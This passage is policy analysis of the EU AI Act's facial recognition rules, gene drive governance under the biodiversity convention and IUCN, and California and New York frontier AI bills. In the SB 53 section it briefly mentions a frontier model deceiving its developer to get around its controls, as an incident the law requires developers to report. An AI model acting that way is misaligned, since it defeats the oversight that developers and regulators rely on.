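The Act treats live use as worse because its effects are immediate and leave little chance to check or correct a mistake (Recital 32). That is a good reason when the concern is wrongful arrest, but a weaker one for privacy, because recordings let police go back to a protest years later and identify people who only afterwards became politically interesting. *AI Act and the Prohibition of Real-Time Biometric Identification: Much ado about nothing?* (2024), published on the legal site Verfassungsblog, discusses the line between live use and use on recordings.

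### What has happened since February 2025

Article 5 began to apply on 2 February 2025, but the rules for enforcing it began to apply only on 2 August 2026. For those eighteen months, live use of facial recognition without a national law was illegal under the Act, but nobody could impose the Act's penalties for it. The maximum fine for a breach is €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, according to the legal guide *Chapter II*. These limits suit companies better than police forces, and the Act leaves each state to decide how far its own public bodies can be fined.

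Official information on live facial recognition under the AI Act is limited. The European Commission published its first review of the prohibitions, *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), in May 2026. Most member states told the Commission they saw no need to change the list, mainly because there was "a lack of practical experience" to judge it by, and some had still not designated authorities to enforce it. The Commission also classified 3,791 press-reported AI incidents, some of which concerned live biometric identification and seemed to fall under Article 5. The review does not give figures on authorisations or list the states that have passed enabling laws. The Commission also does not appear to have published any of the annual reports on live use that the Act requires.

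Police interest has grown. *Facial recognition technology* (2019), a report by the EU's Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA), described examples of live use by national police forces as "sparse". In September 2026, FRA's *Data protection, privacy and new technologies* reported that police in a "growing number" of member states were using remote biometric identification or considering it. That wording covers recorded footage and plans as well as live use, so it is weak evidence about how often anyone has used the exceptions in Article 5.

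#### Italy's enabling decree

Italy is the clearest example of a state taking the Act's first step. Its government drafted a decree to adapt Italian law to the AI Act, including provisions on facial recognition. The Chamber of Deputies halted a vote on 30 July 2026 after criticism from the opposition, according to Euronews' *KI-Gesetz der EU* (2026). The EU warned a day later that using AI to monitor citizens would break the Act, according to Magenta's *Stop UE a Italia su riconoscimento facciale* (2026). Two of the governing parties, Fratelli d'Italia and Forza Italia, had also argued about the decree for a week. The cabinet approved an amended text on 4 August.

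Il Post's *È stato approvato il decreto sul riconoscimento facciale, con qualche modifica* (2026) gives the most detailed account of the Italian decree. The decree allows live identification for two of the Act's three purposes: preventing a serious and specific threat, and finding missing people or victims. It leaves out searches for suspects, so the request about the man at the station would fail in Italy at step one, at least under the article on live use. Police must build a watchlist for each operation and delete it when the authorisation expires. The deputy justice minister, Francesco Paolo Sisto, said police could not use databases filled with large numbers of images from the internet.

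The argument over who gives permission is harder to settle. A senior police officer applies to the public prosecutor, who decides how, when and for how long police may use the system. In an emergency, police can start after phoning the prosecutor, apply within 24 hours, and wait up to another 24 for an answer, so they can scan for up to two days on their own authority. Critics point out that in other parts of Italian criminal procedure a judge gives this kind of permission, since the prosecutor represents one side of the case. However, Italian prosecutors belong to the judiciary, so they may count as "a judicial authority" under the Act.

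Accounts of the final text differ. Il Giornale's *Via libera del governo al decreto sul riconoscimento facciale* (2026) and Vinciguerra's *Riconoscimento facciale e intelligenza artificiale, più garanzie. Tutto il decreto* (2026) both describe a double check by prosecutor and judge. Il Post, relying on the newspaper Il Sole 24 Ore, reports that the procedure for starting a live search had not changed. Both versions may be right, because Sisto said that control would be divided between prosecutor and judge but did not explain how, and the judge's part may concern a different article of the decree.

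That article lets police fit existing cameras with recognition software and switch it on after a crime, but only to identify people who are already suspects. The cabinet also rewrote a clause on places and events with public-order needs, which Il Post calls the most sensitive point of the article. Italian criminal lawyers had objected that the government had moved from talking about a targeted search for a suspect to planning the preventive identification of whole crowds (Domani's *L'Ia all'italiana*). The EU has separate rules for live use and for searches of recordings, and which set applies will depend on how switching on the software after a crime is classified.

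Italy had begun using live facial recognition by 1 October 2026, when *Italy switches on real-time facial recognition as EU calculates risk* (McConvey, 2026) reported the deployment. The first use came about two months after the cabinet's approval.

#### Hungary's law

Hungary legislated on facial recognition without following the Act. In March 2025 its parliament allowed police to use the technology to identify people at banned assemblies, a change aimed at the Budapest Pride march. *AI Consultation Submission high risk classification*, a response to a Commission consultation, argues that the Hungarian law violates Article 5 because it gives police a broad power to identify people remotely, with no technical or procedural safeguards. The argument looks strong if the matching is live, because attending a banned march is nothing like the crimes on the Act's list. An obvious defence would be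 that police photograph the crowd and compare the pictures later. No court had interpreted the Act when the submission was written.

If a national law does not meet the Act's conditions, the prohibition still applies. But national authorities supervise police use, and a state that wants to identify protesters may be slow to discipline its own police for doing so. The Commission can take a state to the EU's Court of Justice, but this usually takes years.

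#### The 2026 amendments

The Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It added two prohibitions to Article 5 that apply from 2 December 2026, neither about facial recognition. One covers realistic sexual imagery of identifiable people made without their consent (*EU AI Act prohibited practices*). The regulation also postponed the obligations for high-risk systems, including the conditions on searching recorded footage, which were due to start in August 2026. The Commission had proposed a delay until December 2027 at the latest. The prohibition on live use is now enforceable, but police rely far more on recordings, and the Act's lighter rule for those has yet to start.

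### Whether the exceptions swallow the ban

Douwe Korff, a professor of international law, wrote before the AI Act passed that it "only contains an in-principle prohibition", with complex conditions and exceptions (Biometric Update's *EU reaches deal on technical details of AI Act*). The Centre for Democracy and Technology Europe, a digital rights group, had warned in 2023 that without resistance from the Parliament, police use would become "the rule and not the exception" (Biometric Update's *Recommendations on remote biometric identification from CDT Europe*).

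Part of their case concerns the total amount of scanning. Each exception lets police look for particular people, but the cameras have to scan everybody. In a large city someone is always missing and someone is always wanted for a serious crime, so a police force that applied often enough could keep a station under nearly continuous scanning, even if each authorisation were properly limited to a weekend. Article 5 does not cap the total, and a judge deciding whether one request is proportionate has no particular reason to add up the others. Owning the equipment makes this more likely, because a force that has paid for a system it may use only occasionally will look for more occasions to use it.

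Supporters of the Act can answer that it bans live recognition unless a state passes a law allowing it. Without such a law, police may not use it even to find a kidnapped child. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* describes the exceptions as narrow, and a state may narrow them further or refuse them. Virginia's similar prohibition lasted only a year, but a European government that decides to allow live recognition has less freedom than Virginia's legislators had, because its law must keep to the three purposes and require prior authorisation. Italy is some evidence for this, since its government softened its decree after the EU's warning and never claimed the power to use live recognition to search for suspects.

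Italy's case also supports the critics. The Act does not oblige any state to allow live facial recognition, yet the Italian government presented its decree as a way to bring national law into line with the Act. A government can copy the EU's list of permitted purposes into its own law and cite the list as a sign that the law is respectable. The Parliament's 2023 text would have ruled out such a law.

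The reply is correct about what the law says, but the critics are predicting how states and police will use it, so the two do not really contradict each other. The prediction can be checked against the annual reports. The critics will have been right about a city if the reports show hundreds of authorisations there and hardly any refusals. If the reports instead show a few searches a year for abducted children, the ban will have remained effective there despite its exceptions.

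## Gene drives: from a moratorium to case-by-case risk assessment

Gene drives fall mainly under the Convention on Biological Diversity, a 1992 UN treaty. The EU passed its AI Act by majority votes, but the convention's 196 parties decide by consensus, so a single determined government can block a restriction. Campaigners sought a moratorium under the convention in 2016 and 2018, and both times the parties called for precaution instead. In 2025 campaigners sought one from the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN), whose members vote, and lost by one vote.

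### How a gene drive spreads

An animal has two copies of most chromosomes and passes one of each pair to each offspring, so an ordinary gene on one copy reaches about half of them. Most engineered gene drives use CRISPR, a tool that cuts DNA at a chosen sequence. The drive sits on one chromosome and makes an enzyme that cuts the matching spot on the other. Cells that produce eggs and sperm then repair the cut by copying the drive into it. As a result, more than 90% of offspring can inherit the trait, according to GeneBites' *Decoding Life* (2026).

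If a share *q* of the chromosomes in a population carry the drive, and copying succeeds with probability *c*, the share in the next generation is *q* + *cq*(1 − *q*). With *c* at 0.9, a parent with one copy passes the drive to 95% of its offspring. A drive that starts on 1% of chromosomes is on 99% after ten generations, or about a year for malaria mosquitoes, while an ordinary gene that gives no advantage would stay at about 1%. This calculation assumes that the animals mate at random and the drive does not harm them.

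Release may be irreversible because the drive spreads on its own, crosses borders with its hosts, and can't be removed by recalling the animals that carry it. Researchers have proposed using a second drive to overwrite a faulty one, but that would require another release and leave engineered DNA in the population. A drive can also fail because cells sometimes repair the cut without copying the drive, leaving a sequence that the enzyme no longer recognises. These resistant copies can then spread.

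These properties make it difficult to start with a small trial, the usual cautious approach. Biologists can release a few thousand insects with an ordinary genetic modification and wait for it to die out, but a small release of a strong gene drive could spread as widely as a full release.

### The moratorium call of 2016

When the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity met in Cancún in December 2016, about 160 civil society groups asked them for a moratorium on developing or releasing gene drives. The parties instead extended a 2014 recommendation urging governments to take a precautionary approach to synthetic biology, a broad term for engineering organisms with modern biotechnology, and to approve field trials only after an appropriate risk assessment. The 2016 decision, *Synthetic biology*, noted that the recommendation "can also apply to some living modified organisms containing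 gene drives". The word "can" left each government to judge whether the recommendation applied, and "some" implied that certain gene drives were exempt without identifying them.

The ETC Group, a campaign organisation, supported the moratorium, but Zundel (2016), writing for the group, presented the outcome as progress and as a warning against the technology.

### The conditions in decision 14/19

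The draft that went to the next conference, in Sharm El-Sheikh, Egypt, in November 2018, still included the option of asking governments to refrain from any release, even for experiments, but in square brackets, which mark text that delegates have not agreed on. Dozens of scientists opposed a moratorium and many environmental groups supported one, according to a news report republished by the Genetic Literacy Project. On 27 November the chair of a working group issued a new draft calling for a precautionary approach. Intellectual Property Watch (2018) reported that by the next morning delegates were divided mainly over whether to single out gene editing.

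The parties adopted decision 14/19 on 29 November. Grens, in *No Ban on Gene Drives*, described it as a treaty that nations had signed, but it is a conference decision, which carries political weight without binding governments in the way the Convention does. The decision, by the parties to the Convention on Biological Diversity, calls on governments to apply a precautionary approach and to "only consider introducing" gene drive organisms, including in experiments, when three conditions hold:

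1. Someone has carried out scientifically sound risk assessments, case by case.
2. Measures are in place to avoid or minimise harm, "as appropriate".
3. "Where appropriate", the government has "sought or obtained" the consent of Indigenous peoples and local communities whom the release may affect, in line with national circumstances and legislation.

A government can meet every condition attached to "only consider" and still release a dangerous organism, even though the phrase sounds like a prohibition with exceptions. The risk assessment must be sound, but it does not have to show that the risk is acceptable. American agencies have been in the same position under the National Environmental Policy Act since *Methow Valley*.

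The consent condition is weaker still. If a government plans to release gene drive mosquitoes near a village and the residents refuse, the government can reply that consent was not appropriate in this case, that its national law does not require it, or that it sought consent, which is all the text requires. The parties listed "prior and informed consent", "free, prior and informed consent" and "approval and involvement" as alternatives because governments disagree about which they accept.

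People across the border have no say under these conditions, although a drive could reach them within a few years. The Cartagena Protocol, the Convention's agreement on modified organisms, requires a government to notify its neighbours of a release that may cross the border and is likely to cause significant harm, but it does not give them a veto.

Supporters of case-by-case assessment reasonably argue that a moratorium would treat alike drives that pose different risks, such as one meant to remove rats from a remote island and one meant to spread through African mosquitoes. But this argument supports an approval requirement with a standard for refusal at least as well as it supports the 2018 text.

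### From monitoring to capacity-building

The parties had also agreed in 2018 that they needed "broad and regular horizon scanning, monitoring and assessing" of new developments in synthetic biology, but they took four years to set this up. At the Montreal conference in December 2022, Brazil wanted to postpone the subject for another two years because it saw no urgency, according to Third World Network, a campaign organisation based in Malaysia. The parties went ahead with a process that a working-group chair had set out in the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2022). A group of experts would assess selected technologies and report back on five topics, including gene drives against disease-carrying insects and invasive species, and vaccines that spread by themselves through wildlife.

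The process gave governments information but no power to stop anything, and it still met strong opposition. According to Third World Network, the parties cut it back in Cali, Colombia, in 2024. Decision 16/21 of the Convention on Biological Diversity instead emphasises an urgent need for training, technology transfer and shared knowledge, especially for developing countries. These countries have good reason to want that help, because a government without trained staff cannot assess a gene drive properly. As a result, the Convention now puts more effort into helping countries use synthetic biology than into monitoring it.

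In Cali the parties also welcomed guidance on assessing the risks of gene drive organisms. Under the Cartagena Protocol, the assessor first identifies new traits that could cause harm, then estimates how likely and how serious each harm would be, and finally advises whether the overall risk is acceptable or manageable. For a gene drive mosquito, the assessor must also consider whether the drive could pass into related species, how resistance might develop and how far the insects would carry the drive. Much of the evidence must come from models and caged insects, since an open trial might amount to a full release.

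Target Malaria, a research consortium that develops modified mosquitoes, approved of the guidance because it calls for case-by-case assessment, and noted that it is voluntary. Regulators who follow every step must still decide for themselves how much risk is too much. In its *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024), the Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research called the Cali outcomes a turning point.

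### What the parties agreed in Yerevan

Governments prepared the next decision in Nairobi in July and August 2026, and Third World Network reports that they ran out of time to resolve their main differences. Target Malaria's *CBD SBSTTA-28* adds that delegates repeatedly defended case-by-case assessment but still disagreed about precaution and horizon scanning. The resulting draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), offered these choices in brackets:

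| Subject | Stronger option | Weaker option |
|---|---|---|
| Precaution | The conference "urges" parties to take a precautionary approach. | It "reminds" them to do so. |
| Plan for building countries' capacity | It "adopts" the plan. | It "takes note of" the plan, which it may also label "voluntary". |
| Expert group | It sets up a new group on subjects such as artificial intelligence and conservation uses. | It decides that a new group "is not necessary". |

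None of these options would have imposed a pause, and the proposed decision mentioned gene drives only in its references to earlier work. Another bracketed paragraph would have noted that there was no clear mechanism for identifying new developments, eight years after the parties agreed they needed one.

The conference in Yerevan, Armenia, ended on 31 October 2026. The Convention on Biological Diversity's *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026) lists synthetic biology and the risk assessment of modified organisms among the subjects of nearly 50 decisions, but it does not give the wording or mention gene drives. The Nairobi draft did not include a moratorium among its options, so the 2018 conditions remain the Convention's main text on releasing gene drives. Delegates had agreed in Nairobi to review all the Convention's work on synthetic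 biology since 2010, but the report is due only before the nineteenth conference, around 2030.

### How consensus weakens a text

The Convention's rules of procedure include a clause that would allow a two-thirds vote on matters of substance when consensus fails. The clause has been in square brackets since the 1990s because the parties have never agreed to adopt it. In practice, a decision passes when nobody formally objects.

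This favours governments that prefer no restriction. If talks fail, countries remain free to authorise gene drive releases under their own laws, so a government that wants this freedom can hold out. Governments that want a moratorium get nothing unless they accept wording the others can tolerate. They can compromise by choosing a milder verb, such as "notes" instead of "urges", or by adding a qualifier that lets a reluctant government agree without changing its plans. For example, "where appropriate" lets governments that do not recognise a right to consent accept a text that mentions it. The resulting text can be vague enough to suit both sides, and Grens found mixed interpretations of the 2018 decision as soon as it was out.

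Negotiators used the same methods on other subjects in Yerevan. *CBD-COP17* (2026), an analysis published by the Heinrich-Böll-Stiftung, the German Green Party's foundation, describes how the Armenian presidency consulted ministers behind closed doors and then wrote compromise texts. The presidency kept a general statement that governments must do more about the underlying causes of biodiversity loss, but deleted a passage on transforming economic and financial systems. It also removed the direct reference to harmful subsidies and encouraged countries to speed up work on the relevant target according to their "national circumstances, priorities and capabilities". Nobody objected, and the president adopted the texts to applause.

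However, the parties have sometimes agreed by consensus to something close to a ban. In 2000 they recommended that governments not approve field tests of "terminator" crops, engineered to produce sterile seeds, until adequate scientific data could justify them. In 2010 they agreed on similar wording against large-scale climate engineering, with an exception for small experiments. No company has sold terminator seeds. But Monsanto, the company most closely associated with them, had already promised in 1999 not to commercialise them, so few governments had much at stake. By 2018 several African governments wanted to keep gene drives available against malaria, and a moratorium needed their agreement.

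### IUCN and Motion 133

IUCN has more than 1,400 members, including governments, public agencies, conservation groups and Indigenous peoples' organisations, but its resolutions do not bind states. In 2004 its members called for a moratorium on further releases of genetically modified organisms, but the area farmers planted with modified crops grew afterwards. In 2016 the members told IUCN's leadership and expert commissions not to endorse gene drive research until they had assessed its implications.

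At the IUCN congress in Abu Dhabi in October 2025, members considered two motions. Motion 87 would adopt a policy on synthetic biology that judged each use separately, while Motion 133 called for a moratorium. The plenary text of Motion 133, IUCN's *Moratorium on genetically engineering wild species in natural ecosystems*, showed a proposed replacement beside the original title, along with other alternative wording in brackets.

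| Part of the motion | Original wording | Proposed wording | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name of the measure | "Moratorium" | "Precautionary deferment" | It sounds like a delay instead of a prohibition. |
| What the title covers | "genetically engineering wild species" | "the release of genetically engineered wild organisms" | Laboratory work falls outside the title. |
| Is engineering wild species compatible with conservation? | Members are "concerned that" it "is not compatible". | Members acknowledge "disagreement about whether" it is. | A judgement becomes a report that people disagree. |
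| Limit on research | No release into open environments | The same, "until robust risk assessment frameworks are developed for this particular use" | The limit gains a condition that would end it. |

Each change could win over a member who disliked the original, but the last change could also have undone the limit. Another clause noted that the Cartagena Protocol, the World Health Organization's guidance on modified mosquitoes and the 2024 gene drive guidance "already provide a framework" for managing the risks, so a developer could have argued that the condition was met on the day members voted.

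The operative paragraph was much stricter than the new title. It called on members to "only consider" releasing products that did not involve modified wild organisms able to reproduce and spread in nature, including gene drive organisms, "until the IUCN World Conservation Congress formally votes to decide otherwise". The "precautionary deferment" was therefore still a moratorium that members were asked to follow.

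The words "only consider" also appear in decision 14/19, where they are much less restrictive. A developer could satisfy that decision with a sound risk assessment, suitable precautions and a request for consent, whereas no assessment could have satisfied Motion 133, because the motion excluded the organisms themselves.

An IUCN motion needs a majority among government members and another among conservation groups and Indigenous organisations. Motion 133 failed by one vote, possibly because it was so broad. Besides gene drives, it covered modified microbes and sprays of genetic material that silence genes, and it would probably have ruled out projects such as replanting forests with American chestnut trees engineered to survive blight.

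Members adopted the case-by-case policy in Motion 87 at the same congress, as EnviroNews Nigeria's *Reactions as IUCN Congress votes to adopt Policy on Synthetic Biology* reports. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research welcomed the policy in its *IUCN WCC 2025 Outcome Statement* (2025), but said that it was "not a blanket endorsement" and that it left decisions to governments. The moratorium would have passed with one more member's support, and it would have ruled out many of the cases that are judged individually under the policy.

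Majority voting did not protect Motion 133 from being watered down, since members were still bargaining over its wording at the plenary. But the vote clearly defeated the motion and left no weaker version in force. The case-by-case policy has since reached the UN talks, where the Nairobi draft listed it among the frameworks that countries could consult.

### Why nobody has released a gene drive

As of early December 2026, nobody has reported releasing an organism with an engineered gene drive into the wild, and no developer is known to have applied for permission. Governments have therefore never had to apply the 2018 conditions to a real proposal.

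This is mostly because the science is unfinished. In 2018 researchers at Imperial College London used a drive that makes female mosquitoes sterile to wipe out caged populations within 7 to 11 generations. Wild mosquitoes are far more genetically varied, and some may already carry sequences that resist the drive. Work on mammals is further behind, and researchers in Adelaide did not report a working drive in laboratory mice until 2022. Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, from August 2026, argues that African countries still need evidence to weigh the benefits against the risks.

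National governments have affected the projects closest to field use more than the UN text has. Target Malaria planned three stages in Burkina Faso: sterile modified male mosquitoes, then a strain that produces mostly male offspring, and finally a gene drive. It released the sterile males in 2019. On 11 August 2025, with national permits, it released the male-producing strain in the village of Souroukoudingan. Less than two weeks later, after a campaign by civil society groups, the military government ordered the project to stop all its work in the country and said the samples would be destroyed.

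The halted mosquitoes did not carry a gene drive. Their modification passes to the usual half of offspring and should disappear over time. The decision therefore did not enforce the UN's conditions, which concern only gene drives, and the government needed no moratorium to make it. Target Malaria still lost the country where its field work was furthest along. Opponents can reasonably say that a national government stopped the work when years of UN negotiation had not. Researchers can reply that a sudden political decision stopped a project that had its permits in order.

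Elsewhere, governments have allowed releases of modified mosquitoes that carry no gene drive. In 2024, the biotechnology company Oxitec began releasing mosquitoes in Djibouti with a gene that kills female offspring before they can bite. The London School of Hygiene & Tropical Medicine announced further research there in *New study to evaluate genetically modified mosquitoes for malaria control in Djibouti*. Because national regulators have approved modified mosquitoes, general hostility to genetic engineering is a less likely explanation for the absence of gene drives.

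The UN text may have led developers to take more care over local consultation, because they knew from 2018 that they would have to show a risk assessment and some form of consent. But Target Malaria also had to obtain national permits and follow World Health Organization guidance, so nobody can say how much of its caution came from the Convention.

A moratorium in 2016 would probably not have prevented any release so far, because no drive was ready. It might have slowed research, since the campaigners wanted to stop development too and funders could have withdrawn. A moratorium may make more difference in Tanzania, where scientists at the Ifakara Health Institute are working on mosquitoes that cannot transmit malaria. Researchers at a national conference in June 2026 backed the approach, according to allAfrica's *Tanzanian Researchers Adopt Gene Drive Technology As a Promising Tool Against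 Malaria* (2026). If the institute's scientists apply for a release, Tanzania's regulators will decide. The parties to the Convention next meet in 2028, and IUCN's members are next due to hold a congress in 2029.

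## Frontier AI bills: from a bar on deployment to disclosure

The UN's conditions for gene drives leave the decision on release to a government, whereas California and New York let the company that built a frontier AI model decide whether to release it. Legislators in both states had first passed bills that barred developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of severe harm. California's governor vetoed that state's bill in 2024. New York's governor signed the other in 2025 with the bar still in it, after legislators agreed to remove the bar later. The laws in both states instead require developers to publish safety documents and report serious incidents.

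### SB 1047 as introduced

Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in California on 7 February 2024. The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations (the arithmetic steps a computer performs) and models of similar ability. It addressed "hazardous capabilities", which would make certain harms significantly easier to cause. These harms were mass-casualty weapons, cyberattacks that did at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure, crimes that a model committed on its own and that did as much damage, and threats of comparable severity.

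Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". To make one, it had to be able to reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, even after other people modified it. A developer could make the determination fairly easily for a model that would score below an existing safe model on every relevant benchmark. Once it certified the determination under penalty of perjury, it was exempt from most of the bill's other duties.

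A developer that could not make the determination could still train the model, but only after taking several precautions:

- It had to protect the model against theft and misuse.
- It had to be able to shut the model down completely, including every copy in its control.
- It had to write a safety and security protocol, with specific tests, and give it to the state.
- It could not begin training if there was still an unreasonable risk that someone, or the model itself, could use a hazardous capability to cause one of the listed harms.

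After training, the developer had to test the model. If the developer still could not make the determination, it had to add safeguards before release, and it had to "refrain from" releasing the model if an unreasonable risk remained. The bill could therefore bar both training and release, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's staff analysis, *SB 1047* (2024).

The bill also created a regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside the state's Department of Technology. The division would review developers' yearly certifications, issue guidance, accredit auditors and advise the attorney general on possible violations. It had no power to approve or refuse a model. The attorney general would enforce the bill and could ask a court for a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of developing the model, excluding labour, and up to 30% for a repeat violation. If there was harm or an imminent threat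 to public safety, the court could order the developer to delete the model.

### The amendments of 2024

The Senate passed SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, and Wiener then narrowed it in a version dated 5 June. In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Zvi, a blogger who follows AI policy, objected most to a new cost test. The bill would now cover a model only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100 million in computing power. Computing gets cheaper every year, so companies could do more and more training without the bill applying. One estimate at the time put the price of 10^26 operations at about $70 million, which would have raised the effective threshold to about 1.4 × 10^26 operations.

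The same version dropped the clause on models of similar ability. It also made clear that a developer did not have to shut down copies outside its control, which mattered to companies that publish their models for anyone to download. Zvi considered most of the other changes useful clarifications. One made a company responsible for the result if it substantially retrained someone else's model.

Two weeks later the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection made the bill stricter in several ways. Its staff noted in their analysis, *SB 1047* (2024), that to "refrain" from something can mean merely trying not to do it, so the bill arguably did not ban the release of a dangerous model. The committee replaced the word with a plain prohibition. But it also removed the bar on training, leaving a general duty to take reasonable measures against the same risks.

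The committee also removed the safety determination, by then called a "limited duty exemption". The California Chamber of Commerce had complained that developers could not train a model until they knew it was safe, which they could not know without training it. This misread the bill, which let a developer without the exemption train its model as long as it took the precautions. The staff argued, more persuasively, that if the bill's premise was that the largest models are inherently risky, it made little sense to excuse some of them from testing.

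The committee's most demanding addition would have required a developer, from 2028, to obtain a certificate of compliance from an accredited outside auditor before using or releasing a model. This counts as an approval requirement on the scale of strictness, although a private auditor would have given the approval and the certificate would have covered compliance with the bill's procedures. No other version of the California or New York bills went as far. The certificate requirement was dropped that summer, and the bill that passed instead required a yearly audit, which a developer did not need to complete before any particular release.

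The last large set of amendments came on 15 August. Calvin, in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, described them for the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, one of the groups that sponsored the bill:

- Wiener removed the Frontier Model Division. An existing agency took over its main tasks, and a nine-member Board of Frontier Models would oversee the work.
- The state could collect civil penalties only for violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.
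- Developers no longer had to certify compliance under penalty of perjury.
- The standard for developers changed from "reasonable assurance" that a model was safe to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence law.
- Developers had to publish their safety protocols and audit reports, with redactions, where previously they had sent them to the state.

The change to penalties mattered most. Under the earlier text, a developer that skipped its safety tests risked a large fine even if nothing went wrong. Under the new text, unless the violation caused harm or put the public in imminent danger, the state could only ask a court for an order, which Calvin noted is hard to get under California law. But the new text also added a publication requirement, which is the part of SB 1047 that later laws kept.

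### The passed text and the veto

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) still had its deployment bar when it passed on 28 and 29 August. It would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of causing or materially enabling a critical harm, such as mass casualties from a biological weapon. The bar also covered a developer's own use of the model for anything except training, testing or legal compliance, so a company could not have kept such a model in-house to write software.

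The passed bill also required a developer to:

- put cybersecurity, a shutdown capability and a safety protocol in place before training
- record its tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them
- hire an independent auditor every year from 2026
- send the attorney general a signed statement of compliance within 30 days of release and every year after that
- report safety incidents within 72 hours
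- set up an anonymous channel for staff, including contractors' staff, to report problems.

To decide whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court would have considered the quality of the developer's protocol, how faithfully the developer followed it, and how it compared with the protocols of companies building similar models. The comparison would have given judges a concrete reference point, but it would also have made a careless developer look normal if the whole industry was careless.

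Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected mainly that the bill used size and cost to decide which models to regulate. He argued that smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that it ignored whether a company was using a model in a high-risk setting, and so applied strict standards to "even the most basic functions" of a large system. He agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe, and wanted clear and enforceable "severe consequences for bad actors".

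In his veto message, Newsom did not criticise the deployment bar or the audits. A bill that covered more models or sorted them by use would have met his main objection. The law he signed exactly a year later still selects models by the amount of computation used to train them, and its main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. It does not cover a small company with a dangerous specialised model, which was the case he had raised. The message therefore explains little of what changed between the two bills.

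### From the expert report to SB 53

When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he asked three academics to recommend an approach: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford University, who had opposed the bill; Jennifer Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley; and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. The resulting *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), published in June 2025, took no position on any bill and described its approach as "trust but verify".

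Bommasani and colleagues argued that the state should first adopt rules that produce information, because the science of testing AI models is immature and developers keep much of what they know to themselves. They recommended that developers publish their safety practices and test results and report harmful incidents once models are in use, and that the law protect whistleblowers and outside researchers who test models. Regulators could then apply the powers they already have, or legislators could see where new ones were needed. Bommasani and colleagues drew partly on the history of consumer products and energy, where they thought the best rules used the industry's expertise and had its claims checked independently.

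California's working group on frontier AI called outside risk assessments essential, according to Inside Global Tech's *California Frontier AI Working Group Issues Final Report on Frontier Model Regulation* (2025). It did not recommend a bar on deployment, and Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* noted the absence of any serious discussion of legal liability. These had been the two hardest questions in the fight over SB 1047, and both were dropped before anyone drafted its successor.

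Wiener's SB 53 began in early 2025 as a bill about whistleblowers and a public computing cluster. After the expert report came out, he added duties to publish safety policies and report incidents. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), a September 2025 staff analysis, calls the bill a "very light-touch approach". Wiener cut the bill back further in amendments dated 5 September, which the staff said were meant to address opponents' concerns.

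| Subject | SB 53 before the September amendments | SB 53 as amended |
|---|---|---|
| Independent audits | Required from 2030 | None |
| Maximum civil penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Revenue at which a company counts as large | $100 million | $500 million |
| Safety incidents to report | Some categories included events that had not yet hurt anyone | Several categories count only if they cause harm |
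| Risks from models a company uses internally | Assessments are public | Summaries go to the state in confidence |
| Whistleblower protection | Covers contractors | Covers employees only |
| False statements about risk | Prohibited | Prohibited, unless made in good faith and reasonable |
| Who adjusts which companies the law covers | The attorney general, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly advice from a state department |

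The findings in the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) closely follow the expert report. Bommasani and colleagues named "Whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations, and public-facing information sharing" as three key instruments for transparency. The equivalent finding in the law leaves out third-party evaluations but names the other two.

SB 53 defines an incident more narrowly than SB 1047 did, as its treatment of theft shows. Hackers who copy a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, can run the model without its developer's safeguards. SB 1047 would have required developers to report such a theft within 72 hours if it demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. SB 53 requires a report only if the theft results in death or bodily injury, and allows 15 days, by which time it is too late for the state to warn anyone. SB 53 does cover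 one kind of near miss. Developers must report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

The cut in penalties was larger than the drop from $10 million to $1 million, because SB 1047 tied its maximum to the cost of the computing power used in training. A model trained with $1 billion of computing power could have brought a penalty of $100 million, or $300 million for a repeat violation. The new $1 million maximum for one violation equals 0.2% of a year's revenue for the smallest company that counts as large under SB 53. SB 53 is tougher in one respect, because the state can penalise a company for failing to comply even if nobody is harmed.

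### New York's RAISE Act

New York's legislature passed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, sponsored by Assembly member Alex Bores and Senator Andrew Gounardes, in June 2025. The bill dropped much of SB 1047 but kept its central clause, barring large developers from deploying a frontier model if doing so would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. It defined critical harm as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a weapon of mass destruction or from a model acting on its own in ways that would be criminal for a person. Large developers also had to publish a safety protocol, put safeguards in place and report safety incidents within 72 hours.

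Bommasani and colleagues listed New York among the states considering yearly third-party audits, but that requirement was in an earlier draft. The bill that passed required only that developers review their own protocols every year. It set penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. SB 1047's percentages would have given the same amounts for a model that cost $100 million to train, the cheapest model the California bill covered. Unlike SB 1047, the New York bill had no rules on training or shutdown and created no new regulator.

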